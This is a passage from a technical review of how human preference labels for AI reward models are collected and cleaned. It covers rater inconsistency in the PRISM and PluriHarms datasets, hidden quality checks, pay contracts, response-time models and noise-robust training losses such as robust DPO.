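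For the four unequal pairs, raters scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases. One rater gave 100 to the milder cat request and 6 to the graphic one, which looks like a mistake. Reversals were most common for two questions about objects people use to injure themselves. In one, the user explained that they wanted to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues thought this made the question less harmful, but a rater could reasonably distrust the explanation.

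### Why the median PRISM rater looks so inconsistent

The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, almost three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures almost certainly come from different sets of pairs. An appendix describes a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median rater's 56.4%. A median can also exceed the pooled rate within a single set if a few consistent raters supply most of the pairs.

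The larger pool has about 31 pairs per rater, far too many to come from people typing the same message twice, so it probably consists mostly of different answers to the same message. Four answers to one opening message make six pairs, so a typical rater's five or six conversations would produce about 30. Raters were supposed to score good and bad answers differently, so if this explanation is right, the 56.4% mainly measures how often they saw a clear difference in quality, and the 19.9% is the better estimate of inconsistency.

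### Sorting 44 cases into four kinds

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. In one example, a person wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers argue that no plausible preference about a polite greeting could produce scores across the whole scale.

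They sorted the 44 cases into four kinds and proposed a different treatment for each:

| Kind of response | Proposed treatment | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference about the item | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
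| Measurement artefact: the score comes from confusion or careless reading | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Train on it, and preserve differences between people | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a user's condemnation of anyone who leads an insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

These distinctions matter to researchers who want to adapt models to individual users instead of averaging everyone's preferences. Adapting makes sense if two people sincerely disagree about Kanye West, but adapting a model to someone's arbitrary scores for greetings would only fit it to noise.

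However, the classification depends heavily on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues considered the type of message, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but it partly reflects their own rule, since they used the type of message to choose the category.

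They concede that a non-attitude can produce the same scores as a very unstable constructed preference. One person rated the same correct answer 89 one time and 15 another, on the question of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for an outdoor treasure hunt). That person may have had no view, or may have wanted detail one time and brevity the other.

The 57% also applies only to pairs that were already inconsistent, so a developer can't use it to estimate what share of all PRISM scores are non-attitudes. Even for inconsistent pairs the figure is imprecise. If the 44 cases were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 points either way.

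### Identical answers on the same screen

Some of the 44 cases may have another explanation. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model, and a model sometimes writes the same short reply twice, so some raters may have been scoring identical replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but several of their examples look more like copies. In one, a user says thank you and the model's reply mentions its tips on investing money. In another, the reply suggests moving on from a discussion of slavery and racism. A user is unlikely to have typed the same message in two such conversations and received the same reply word for word.

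Four of the nine published PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50. Raters couldn't see the numbers, so they had no reason to aim for a round one. If the slider started in the middle, some people may have scored one copy and left the other's slider untouched. These cases would then be measurement artefacts, and the remedy would be to change the interface or delete duplicate answers. PRISM is public, so other researchers can check whether the two scores came from the same turn.

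This can't fully explain the three scores for "Hello", because PRISM showed at most two answers from one model at a time. But people may have scored the greeting relative to the other answers on the screen. A plain "How can I help you?" looks better next to a confused reply than next to a warmer one. A rater who used the slider to rank the answers could give the greeting very different scores without changing their mind about it.

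### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is a directional error. When they split the raters in half by consistency, the more consistent half scored harm 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

This analysis does not use repeated or reworded requests. The researchers had language models group the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater on each theme with at least five requests:

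inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

A low ratio means a rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests, because Li and colleagues selected requests from across the whole range of harm. Suppose one privacy request is about how schools store grades and another is for help stealing an identity. A rater who gives them 20 and 90 will have a higher ratio than one who gives both 90, even though the first rater has distinguished between them more carefully.

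The upper limit of the scale could also create the link with harm by itself. Two raters might rank five child-safety requests in the same order, but the strict rater gives them 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100, while the lenient rater gives them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Their variances are 10 and 250. Dividing by each rater's variance on random requests corrects for people who use only a small part of the scale, but doesn't solve this problem. If both raters score harmless requests near 0, that variance could be 900 for each of them. The ratios would then be 0.01 and 0.28, and the strict rater would look far more consistent even though neither has contradicted themselves.

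The leniency finding therefore needs to be tested with actual repeated ratings. Researchers could ask people to score the same borderline requests twice, some days apart, and check whether those who change their scores most are also more lenient. Because borderline requests fall near the middle of the scale, strict and lenient raters would have similar room to change their scores.

### What happens when developers filter raters

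According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters shifts average harm scores by over 13 points. But 13.2 points is the difference between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one shifts the overall average by only half that, or 6.6 points. For instance, if the more consistent half averages 60 and the other half 46.8, the overall average is 53.4, and filtering raises it to 60.

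Ghafouri and colleagues also state in the abstract that filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of more consistent raters reached the opposite verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of less consistent raters did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to combine both counts (28 of 150), but a developer who filtered out inconsistent raters would get only the 17 reversals.

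Small panels also give unstable verdicts on close cases, regardless of who is on them. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will call it harmful 59% of the time, so two such panels will disagree 48% of the time. The researchers repeated their sampling, which should reduce this problem, but they report no comparison with a randomly chosen half of the raters. Any stricter group would reverse some verdicts, and PluriHarms has an unusually large share of requests close enough for that to happen.

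The researchers tested whether race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse or several psychological measures predicted which raters would be inconsistent, and found no useful predictor. They conclude that inconsistency is not confined to an identifiable group of bad raters. In the news survey by Clayton and colleagues, by contrast, older people were much more consistent than younger ones, though that survey used repeated choices.

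The same analysis is also a reason for caution about filtering out raters at all. After accounting for those traits, only about 11% of the remaining variation in the ratio came from lasting differences between raters, while about 51% came from differences between themes. A developer might learn more by checking which themes produce scattered scores than by removing the raters with the highest averages.

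Filtering by consistency could also remove raters who think carefully. A rater who gives 100 to every request that mentions a crime will be very consistent, while one who considers who might be asking, and why, may hesitate and score the same request differently when it is repeated.

Other evidence suggests that many PluriHarms raters had fairly stable standards. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one rater's scores on 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it was given the average scores of all raters instead. If people had been scoring arbitrarily, their own scores would not have led to better predictions than the group's. Some of the improvement may come from habits such as scoring everything high, so the result doesn't prove that the model had learned people's values.

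### Inattention, noise models and the missing test

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. PluriHarms excluded eight people who failed a check. The others gave three plainly harmful requests an average rating of 92 and three harmless ones an average of 7, so as a group they were clearly reading the requests.

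But the checks can't rule out occasional lapses. A person who loses concentration on one request in 20 has an 86% chance of passing all three attention checks but would still give careless scores to seven or eight of the 150 requests. These lapses could explain some of the most extreme contradictions, such as the reactor requests scored 100 and 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to another objection, that developers already have statistical models for noisy labels, including models that estimate the reliability of each rater and item. They argue that one noise model can't replace their four categories, because only some of the categories carry information about what a rater values. They also argue that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean towards leniency.

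The evidence for that lean is weak, for the reasons above. A model that estimates reliability could also give non-attitudes a weight close to zero, which is one of the treatments the researchers recommend. Their reply is stronger for measurement artefacts. If a confusing slider produces the wrong score, statistical weighting can reduce its effect, but only a better interface can capture what the person thought.

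The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model. To test this, a developer could train one reward model on all the labels, a second on labels from the more consistent raters, and a third on the same number of labels as the second, but from randomly chosen raters. The third model is needed because training on fewer labels can make a model worse even if those labels are more reliable. Experts who hadn't supplied any of the training labels could then judge which model ranked new answers best.

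### Items that divide raters in one format but not another

Whether two raters disagree about an item can also depend on how the developer asks. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same two people judge each item in two tasks. In one they scored answers, and in the other they chose between answers and said how much better one was. An item counted as ambiguous if the two raters were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. About 10% of items were ambiguous in the scoring task and 13% in the choice task.

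The two lists of ambiguous items had an overlap of only 0.25, on a measure where identical lists would score 1 and unrelated lists of this size would score about 0.11. The lists should be more similar if some items are hard to judge however a developer presents them. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

The same two people judged each item in both formats, so a lasting difference in their values should often have appeared in both. The low overlap suggests that many of the large disagreements had another cause. However, the formats don't measure quite the same thing. If one rater gives both answers a 5 and the other gives both a 2, their scores differ by three points for each answer, but they agree that neither answer is better.

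Ordinary inconsistency would also reduce the overlap. Suppose that a fifth of the items are hard in both formats and produce a large disagreement 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest. If chance alone then decides which items split the raters in each format, 12% of items will be ambiguous in each, but the two lists will overlap by only 0.28. The observed overlap of 0.25 is therefore compatible with items being equally hard in both formats.

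Dsouza and Kovatchev found that removing the ambiguous items raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for choices, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But deleting the largest disagreements would raise agreement whatever their cause. It removes sincere differences of opinion along with mistakes, as filtering raters by consistency might. To tell the two apart, a developer could ask both raters to judge the ambiguous items again in the same format. If both repeat their original scores, they probably disagree about the answer. If one moves towards the other, the original gap was more likely a lapse or a weak preference.

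## Catching careless raters with hidden checks, pay and response times

Once the labels are in, a developer often can't tell careless ones from sincere ones. Telling them apart is easier while raters are still working, because the developer controls what they see next. The developer can mix hidden checks into the ordinary work, tie pay to the results of those checks, record how long each choice takes, and let raters say they see no difference between the options.

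### What each hidden check can catch

| Hidden check | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items with known answers | Random clicking, misread instructions | Lapses on harder pairs, raters who recognise the test items |
| Repeats with the sides switched | Random clicking, always choosing the same side | Stable habits, such as choosing the longer answer |
| Comparison with an expert | Errors in ordinary labels, including factual mistakes the rater overlooked | Whether a rater who disagrees was careless or has different tastes |

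Hidden items with known answers mainly test whether raters read the answers. A rater who clicks at random will get about half of them wrong, but one who always chooses the longer answer will score 80% without reading anything if the longer answer is right in 80% of the items. The developer can bring that score down to 50% by making the shorter answer right half the time. Pairing a confident wrong answer with a hedged correct one would similarly test whether raters defer to confident answers.

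Suppose a careful rater gets 90% of hidden items right and a careless one gets 70%. The table shows how often a test of each length would misjudge them:

| Hidden items | Pass mark | Careful rater fails | Careless rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

A test needs about 40 items to keep both kinds of mistake, failing careful raters and passing careless ones, near 5%. A short test is especially unfair when most raters are careful. If 10 out of 100 raters are careless, a ten-item test fails about 24 careful raters and 8 or 9 careless ones, while a 40-item test fails about 4 careful raters and 9 careless ones.

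A check with repeated pairs needs a similar number, about 36, if a rater's errors on the two occasions are independent. The careful rater would then give the same answer twice 82% of the time and the careless one 58%. An expert who is right 90% of the time would agree with the careful rater on 82% of items and with the careless one on 66%, so this check needs about 78 comparisons. Any of these checks is practical for someone who labels 1,000 pairs, but not for someone who labels 50 and leaves.

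### Hidden items that look like ordinary work

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden items need near-certain answers and should look like the rest of the task. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred of them, because raters can game a small set more easily.

To find suitable pairs cheaply, they had a reward model predict which answer people would prefer and kept the pairs where it was most certain. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. They suggest that experts then screen the selected pairs.

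They tested these disguised items on Prolific against items containing an obvious instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every hidden item right were more accurate on the rest of the work than raters who missed at least one, and the difference was larger for the disguised items. This makes sense because an obvious instruction mostly tests whether someone notices instructions, and many survey respondents who passed attention checks still acquiesced heavily. But the whole experiment had only 90 raters, and "accuracy" on preference pairs depends on whose label counts as correct, so some of the less accurate raters may have had unusual tastes.

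Choosing hidden items with a reward model can also build the model's biases into the checks. If the model scores longer answers higher, the pairs it predicts with most confidence will tend to be those where the longer answer wins, so raters who always choose the longer answer will pass.

### A contract for effort the company can't see

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the same research group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats labelling as a contract problem. A company wants careful labels but can't observe how carefully a rater works. The rater chooses an effort level, η, which is the share of pairs they label carefully, and flips a coin on the rest. At η = 0.8, for example, one label in five is a coin flip.

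Even a fully careful rater may disagree with an expert, because people have different preferences. In this model the chance that they agree is:

agreement with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how strongly raters and the expert lean the same way. If a careful rater and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing A on every pair, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. Their agreement is 58% when the rater is always careful and 56.4% when η is 0.8. The difference is small because both people's choices are already close to random.

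Liu, Wang and colleagues propose using hidden repeats instead. If a careful rater changes their answer with probability δ/2, then:

same-rater consistency = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

The next table uses these formulas to estimate how many checks are needed to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake.

| Check and type of pair | Matches at η = 1 | Matches at η = 0.8 | Checks needed |
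|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, careful people choose A 70% of the time | 58% | 56.4% | About 10,300 |
| Expert, careful people choose A 95% of the time | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
| Repeat, careful raters change 5% of answers | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Repeat, careful raters change 23% of answers | 77% | 71.6% | About 700 |

Real datasets mix clear and close pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a best case in which the checker knows how people in general would split on every pair. On three of four public datasets, an expert check would still need 100 to 500 labels per rater to be reasonably reliable. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert might have to re-examine several hundred of them for each weekly check. The researchers point out that a company able to afford this might as well have the experts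 do the labelling.

The case for repeats depends on careful raters seldom changing their minds. For their main comparison of contracts, the researchers set δ at 0.02, so a careful rater changes only 1% of answers. People in the studies described earlier were much less consistent, repeating 77% of choices between survey profiles and 68% between chatbot answers. Carelessness may explain some of that inconsistency, but repeats alone can't show how much. A consistency of 77% could come from a rater who is always careful and often wavers (η = 1, δ = 0.46), or from one who never wavers but flips a coin on 46% of pairs (η = 0.54, δ = 0).

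Another assumption of the model is that careless raters choose at random. Paying for consistency alone would reward raters who always choose the longer answer, so developers should combine repeated items with hidden items where the longer answer is wrong.

### How to pay for careful labels

The company in the model can offer a bonus to raters whose score on the checks reaches a threshold, or it can make pay rise in proportion to the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company sees the rater's effort directly. The company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks as the number of checked items, n, grows:

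loss with a threshold bonus ∝ 1 / √(n log n)

loss with proportional pay ∝ 1 / n

Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the loss by about 56% with a threshold bonus and by 75% with proportional pay. The threshold does worse because, as the test becomes more precise, raters can ease off and stay just above the pass mark, so they still risk missing the bonus. Proportional pay always gives them a reason to do slightly better. The researchers prove that no other contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n.

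Chance matters because raters in the model dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for pay that partly depends on luck. If they cared only about their average pay, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. In practice, a careful rater may need the money this week, and with the 40-item test above, 4% of careful raters would lose a threshold bonus by bad luck.

More informative checks also reduce the loss. At η = 0.9, a repeat that careful raters answer consistently 95% of the time gives about 90 times as much information about effort as an expert comparison on pairs that split 70 to 30, so with proportional pay the company would need about 90 times as many expert comparisons as repeats to do equally well.

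These results describe how the loss shrinks but not its size, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to buy 50 checks or 500. They also don't prove that proportional pay is better when n is small. The researchers simulated the contracts with assumed costs of effort and did not test them on workers.

Experiments with real workers are less encouraging. In the studies by Hata and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues described earlier, neither a stricter accuracy requirement nor a bonus for the top tenth of workers clearly improved accuracy. Pay may work better when raters know how to improve but skip steps to save time. It can't help raters who don't know their answers are wrong.

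### Inferring the strength of a preference from time

Response times are very easy to collect, and they might reveal how strong a preference is. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, which *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces to work by the psychologist Roger Ratcliff in 1978. In this model, a person comparing A and B gathers noisy evidence over time. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the option they value more. They choose A when the total reaches an upper threshold, a, and B when it reaches a lower one, −a.

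If v is the difference in value between A and B, then:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = a × (P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)) / v

When v is zero, the average time is a². The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2av. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that the model reduces to the standard logit model of choice when researchers ignore response times. A cautious person has a higher threshold and decides more slowly but more consistently.

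Suppose two equally good answers take 20 seconds to decide between, not counting the time spent reading them. The model then predicts:

| Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds |
| 73% | 18.5 seconds |
| 95% | 12.2 seconds |
| 99% | 8.5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5.8 seconds |

Response times add the most information when preferences are strong. Telling a 99% preference from a 99.9% one takes hundreds of choices, because raters pick the preferred option almost every time in both cases, but the average response time differs by about a third. When preferences are weak, average response times are nearly the same across preference strengths, so they add little.

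Shen Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* to find a person's favourite option through a series of questions. Their method divides the average choice, counting A as 1 and B as −1, by the average decision time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants' choices and times in three real datasets, then simulated further answers from each fitted model. In these simulations, using decision times consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong favourite.

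*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to neural network reward models. Its training objective still works when the estimates of average response time are somewhat wrong. In one test on artificial data, the objective reduced the squared error of the estimated rewards by 29% to 50% compared with using choices alone. It reduced the value lost by picking the worse option by less, about 14% to 20%.

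They also reported large improvements on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of computer-generated images. The images and prompts were real, but an existing reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. Like the simulations by Shen Li and colleagues, this result shows how useful response times would be if raters behaved as the theory predicts, but not whether they do.

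### When a fast click means that nobody read the answers

A rater who hasn't read either answer can also choose in two seconds. Jenke and King found that people who answered that quickly were no more consistent than chance. If a developer assumes every fast choice shows a strong preference, these clicks could have too much influence.

The harm careless raters do depends on how they choose. Suppose half the raters take 18.5 seconds and choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true score gap of 1, while the other half click at random after two seconds. The choices alone give a gap of 0.47. Dividing choices by times, with the 20-second baseline fixed, gives 0.90. Random clicking has little effect on this second estimate because it reduces A's lead over B and the average time by similar proportions.

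A fast habit is much more damaging. Suppose the careful half of the raters find the answers equally good, and the other half always choose the longer one after two seconds. The longer answer gets 75% of the choices, which gives a score gap of 1.1. The average time is only 11 seconds, so the method that uses response times raises the gap to 1.8, which makes the habit look like an even stronger preference.

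Published methods offer little protection against this. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long response times, which would limit the effect of a rater who takes a break but not of one who clicks immediately. Shen Li and colleagues acknowledge that varying attention among crowdworkers is a limitation and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable responses, which might work in a laboratory but would be hard to require of thousands of people working at home.

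*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones, without assuming an exact formula for time. Comparing raters only with themselves prevents a naturally quick person from seeming to have stronger preferences than everyone else. With simulated times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary training. But if a rater answers some pairs without reading them, those pairs will rank as that rater's strongest preferences.

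When Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method with real response times, its rankings performed poorly. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. Raters also had to record the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and give reasons, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Reading time may also have interfered, since people take longer over long answers even when one is clearly better.

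Agreement among the four raters was a better measure of a preference's strength than the raters' own descriptions of it as slight or clear. Using agreement in training improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the descriptions improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement is still an imperfect measure, because raters can share a bias.

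For now, response times are more useful for deciding which labels to check than for measuring preferences. Two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a ten-second choice is suspicious, although an obvious refusal could explain it. The developer can repeat some of the rater's fastest pairs with the sides switched. If passing means choosing the same answer again in at least ten of 13 repeats, a rater who is 90% consistent would pass 97% of the time, compared with 5% for someone flipping a coin. Slow work needs checking too, since speed had no link with agreement in the Setswana study.

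### Offering "tie" and "cannot tell"

If raters have to choose A or B, those who see no difference must report a preference they don't have. Suppose 30 raters prefer A, 30 prefer B and 40 have no preference. If those 40 all choose A because it is longer, A wins 70 to 30. A "tie" button would let them report that they have no preference, leaving the other votes evenly split.

Survey experiments show that some people invent opinions. Schuman and Presser (1980), in *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance*, asked Americans about bills that hardly anyone had heard of. Roughly three in ten gave an opinion when the question did not mention "don't know", compared with about one in ten when it did.

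But a "no opinion" option also attracts people who could have answered. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. "No opinion" was more common among people with less education, among people who put little effort into the survey, and on later questions. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, as it should have if many people had been inventing opinions. Some of those who would have chosen "no opinion" therefore probably had real views.

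A paid "cannot tell" button removes some random labels but also gives raters less reason to read. Suppose a hidden item pays 8 cents for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 6 cents for "cannot tell". Raters then earn more by choosing an answer only if they are more than 75% sure, which discourages guessing. But a rater who could become 90% sure by reading would earn 7.2 cents on average, only 1.2 cents more than by clicking "cannot tell" straight away. Without the button, the alternative to reading would be a coin flip worth 4 cents on average, so reading would earn an extra 3.2 cents.

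Developers should offer "tie" and "cannot tell" as separate buttons, because a rater who finds two poems equally good has given useful information, while one who can't follow a proof has not. Asking for a short reason after "cannot tell" would make raters less likely to choose it just to save time. Including a few pairs with a clearly better response among the hidden checks would show who uses either button to avoid reading.

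The developer also has to decide how to count ties. Suppose A gets 40 votes, B gets 20, and 40 raters call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 67% of the remaining votes and the score gap is 0.69. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.41. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, but note that ties could help identify small differences.

### Raters who ask a language model

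Some raters may paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model to write summaries when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. Preference labels may be easier to outsource than summaries, because the rater only has to copy one letter and leaves no text to inspect.

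Hidden checks are poorly suited to catching raters who copy a chatbot's answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A chatbot should also do well on hidden items chosen because a reward model finds them easy. Model judges rarely change their verdicts, so a rater who copies them will look more consistent than most careful people. A bonus for passing the checks would reward this copying. A script can also get past a minimum response time by waiting two minutes before clicking.

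The copied labels would also carry the chatbot's biases. Suppose people split evenly between a long answer and a short one, but a popular chatbot chooses the long one 70% of the time. If 30% of raters copy its verdicts, the long answer gets 56% of the labels. Agreement between raters may also rise, as it does when raters are shown suggested labels.

A developer could have a sample of raters label a random set of pairs under supervision, without access to a chatbot, and compare the results with work done at home. Suppose supervised labels match the chatbot's on 65% of pairs, copied labels would match on 95%, and home labels match on 74%. The estimated share of home labels that were copied is (74 − 65) / (95 − 65), or 30%. This assumes that the developer knows which chatbot people use and that supervision doesn't otherwise change how they judge. The developer could also include hidden checks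 using pairs that current chatbots reliably get wrong and attentive people get right, but would have to replace them as chatbots improve.

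## Correcting preference labels during training

Hidden checks and better pay still leave some bad labels, so a developer may also try to correct for them during training. How well this works depends mostly on whether the errors are biased in one direction.

Suppose 60% of raters truly prefer answer A to answer B. If random mistakes flip 20% of the labels, A still wins with 56% of them: 48% from raters who prefer A and 8% from raters who prefer B. But if 20% of the labels go to B regardless of the rater's preference, because B sounds more confident, A loses with only 48%.

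The second kind of error reverses the result with only 12% of all labels wrong, compared with 20% in the first case, because 40% of the labels that go to B automatically would have gone there anyway.

More raters make the second problem worse. With 100 labels, A would still win about 31% of the time by luck, but with 10,000 it would almost never win. The expected winner changes from A to B when automatic labels for B exceed one sixth of the total, because at one sixth A's share is 60% × (1 − 1/6) = 50%. For a pair that splits 52 to 48, 4% is enough. Random flips change the expected winner only if they affect more than half the labels.

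### A loss that allows for random flips

A reward model learns by minimising a loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. For one pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. If the model gives A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when it is B.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed this loss to allow for random flips. They designed it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but it works for reward models too. If e is the share of labels that random errors flip, then:

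corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, suppose the correct label is A, and write L(A) and L(B) for the ordinary losses on the two labels. The record says A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so the average corrected loss is:

[(1 − e)² L(A) − e(1 − e) L(B) + e(1 − e) L(B) − e² L(A)] / (1 − 2e)

The two L(B) terms cancel, leaving L(A) multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Dividing by 1 − 2e makes the average exactly L(A). The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning its average equals the loss the model would have had on clean labels. With e at 0.2 and the model above, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the record says A and 1.65 when it says B. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 0.31 again.

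The minus sign matters. An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident, but random flips have already pulled the recorded shares towards 50%, so it moves the model further from the truth. For the pair that 60% of raters prefer, with 20% of labels flipped, the three losses lead to these results:

| Loss | Share for A that fits best | Score gap |
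|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 0.24 |
| Conservative | 54% | 0.14 |
| Corrected | 60% | 0.41 |

In general, the corrected loss fits a share of (p − e)/(1 − 2e), where p is the recorded share. Clayton and colleagues applied the same correction to survey results.

A drawback of the correction is that it pushes harder on wrong labels as well as right ones. When the model already predicts a label with 95% confidence, ordinary training hardly changes the scores, but the corrected loss pushes almost eight times as hard on that label when e is 0.2. Conflicting labels on similar pairs normally keep the scores from growing too far apart. But a model that memorises individual labels can widen its score gaps indefinitely, because the corrected loss has no lower bound.

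Noisy labels also contain less information. The researchers calculate that the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels. That is about 1.6 times when e is 0.1, 2.8 times when it is 0.2 and 25 times when it is 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the loss on film reviews. A small language model had to continue each review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the "true" preferences. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, reviews scored 0.88 on average with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. With the corrected loss they averaged 0.99, the same as with training on clean labels.

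The advantage was smaller on human labels. Using Anthropic's preference dataset, the researchers measured how much each method improved a model's win rate over its starting version. For Llama 2 7B, the improvement was 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with the conservative version. The methods ranked in the same order on a smaller model, with improvements of 24%, 22% and 18%. Language models chose the winners, so the test did not measure whether people would have preferred the results.

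### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The developer has to choose e. If the true flip rate is 20%, a wrong choice has the following effect on two different pairs:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted share when 60% truly prefer A | Fitted share when 95% truly prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 77% |
| 10% | 57.5% | 84% |
| 20% | 60% | 95% |
| 30% | 65% | Gap grows without limit |
| 40% | 80% | Gap grows without limit |

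Assuming too low a flip rate leaves some of the problem uncorrected, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates every preference. Clear pairs are the most sensitive: the score gap for the 95% pair grows without limit once the assumed rate reaches 23%, only three percentage points above the true rate. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore choose a low value.

Chowdhury and colleagues tried flip rates from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's data and found that 10% worked best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends between 5% and 20%. Repeated questions seem to support the upper part of this range, since people who rejudged chatbot answers after three days matched their earlier judgments 68% of the time, which converts to a flip rate of 20%.

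But that conversion can overstate e, because the Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for raters wavering on close pairs. If a rater has a steady 73% chance of choosing A, the survey formula gives a flip rate of 27% even if the rater never makes a mistake. Using that figure in the corrected loss would count the same wavering twice. Estimating e from repeated pairs with an obvious winner is safer, because a sincere change of mind is unlikely there.

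### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Raters probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In Wu's label-flipping experiment, errors on close pairs did more damage than the same number spread at random, so a correction that assumes a single flip rate may miss the most damaging errors.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair while training the language model. They predict it from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable the language model finds their wording, and how far apart the model scores them. If P is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the loss for a pair is:

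−log[(1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P)]

Unlike the corrected loss above, this one has a lower limit, so memorising labels cannot reduce it forever. It also gives little weight to a label to which the model assigns a very low probability. If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, the model learns the opposite of the recorded preference.

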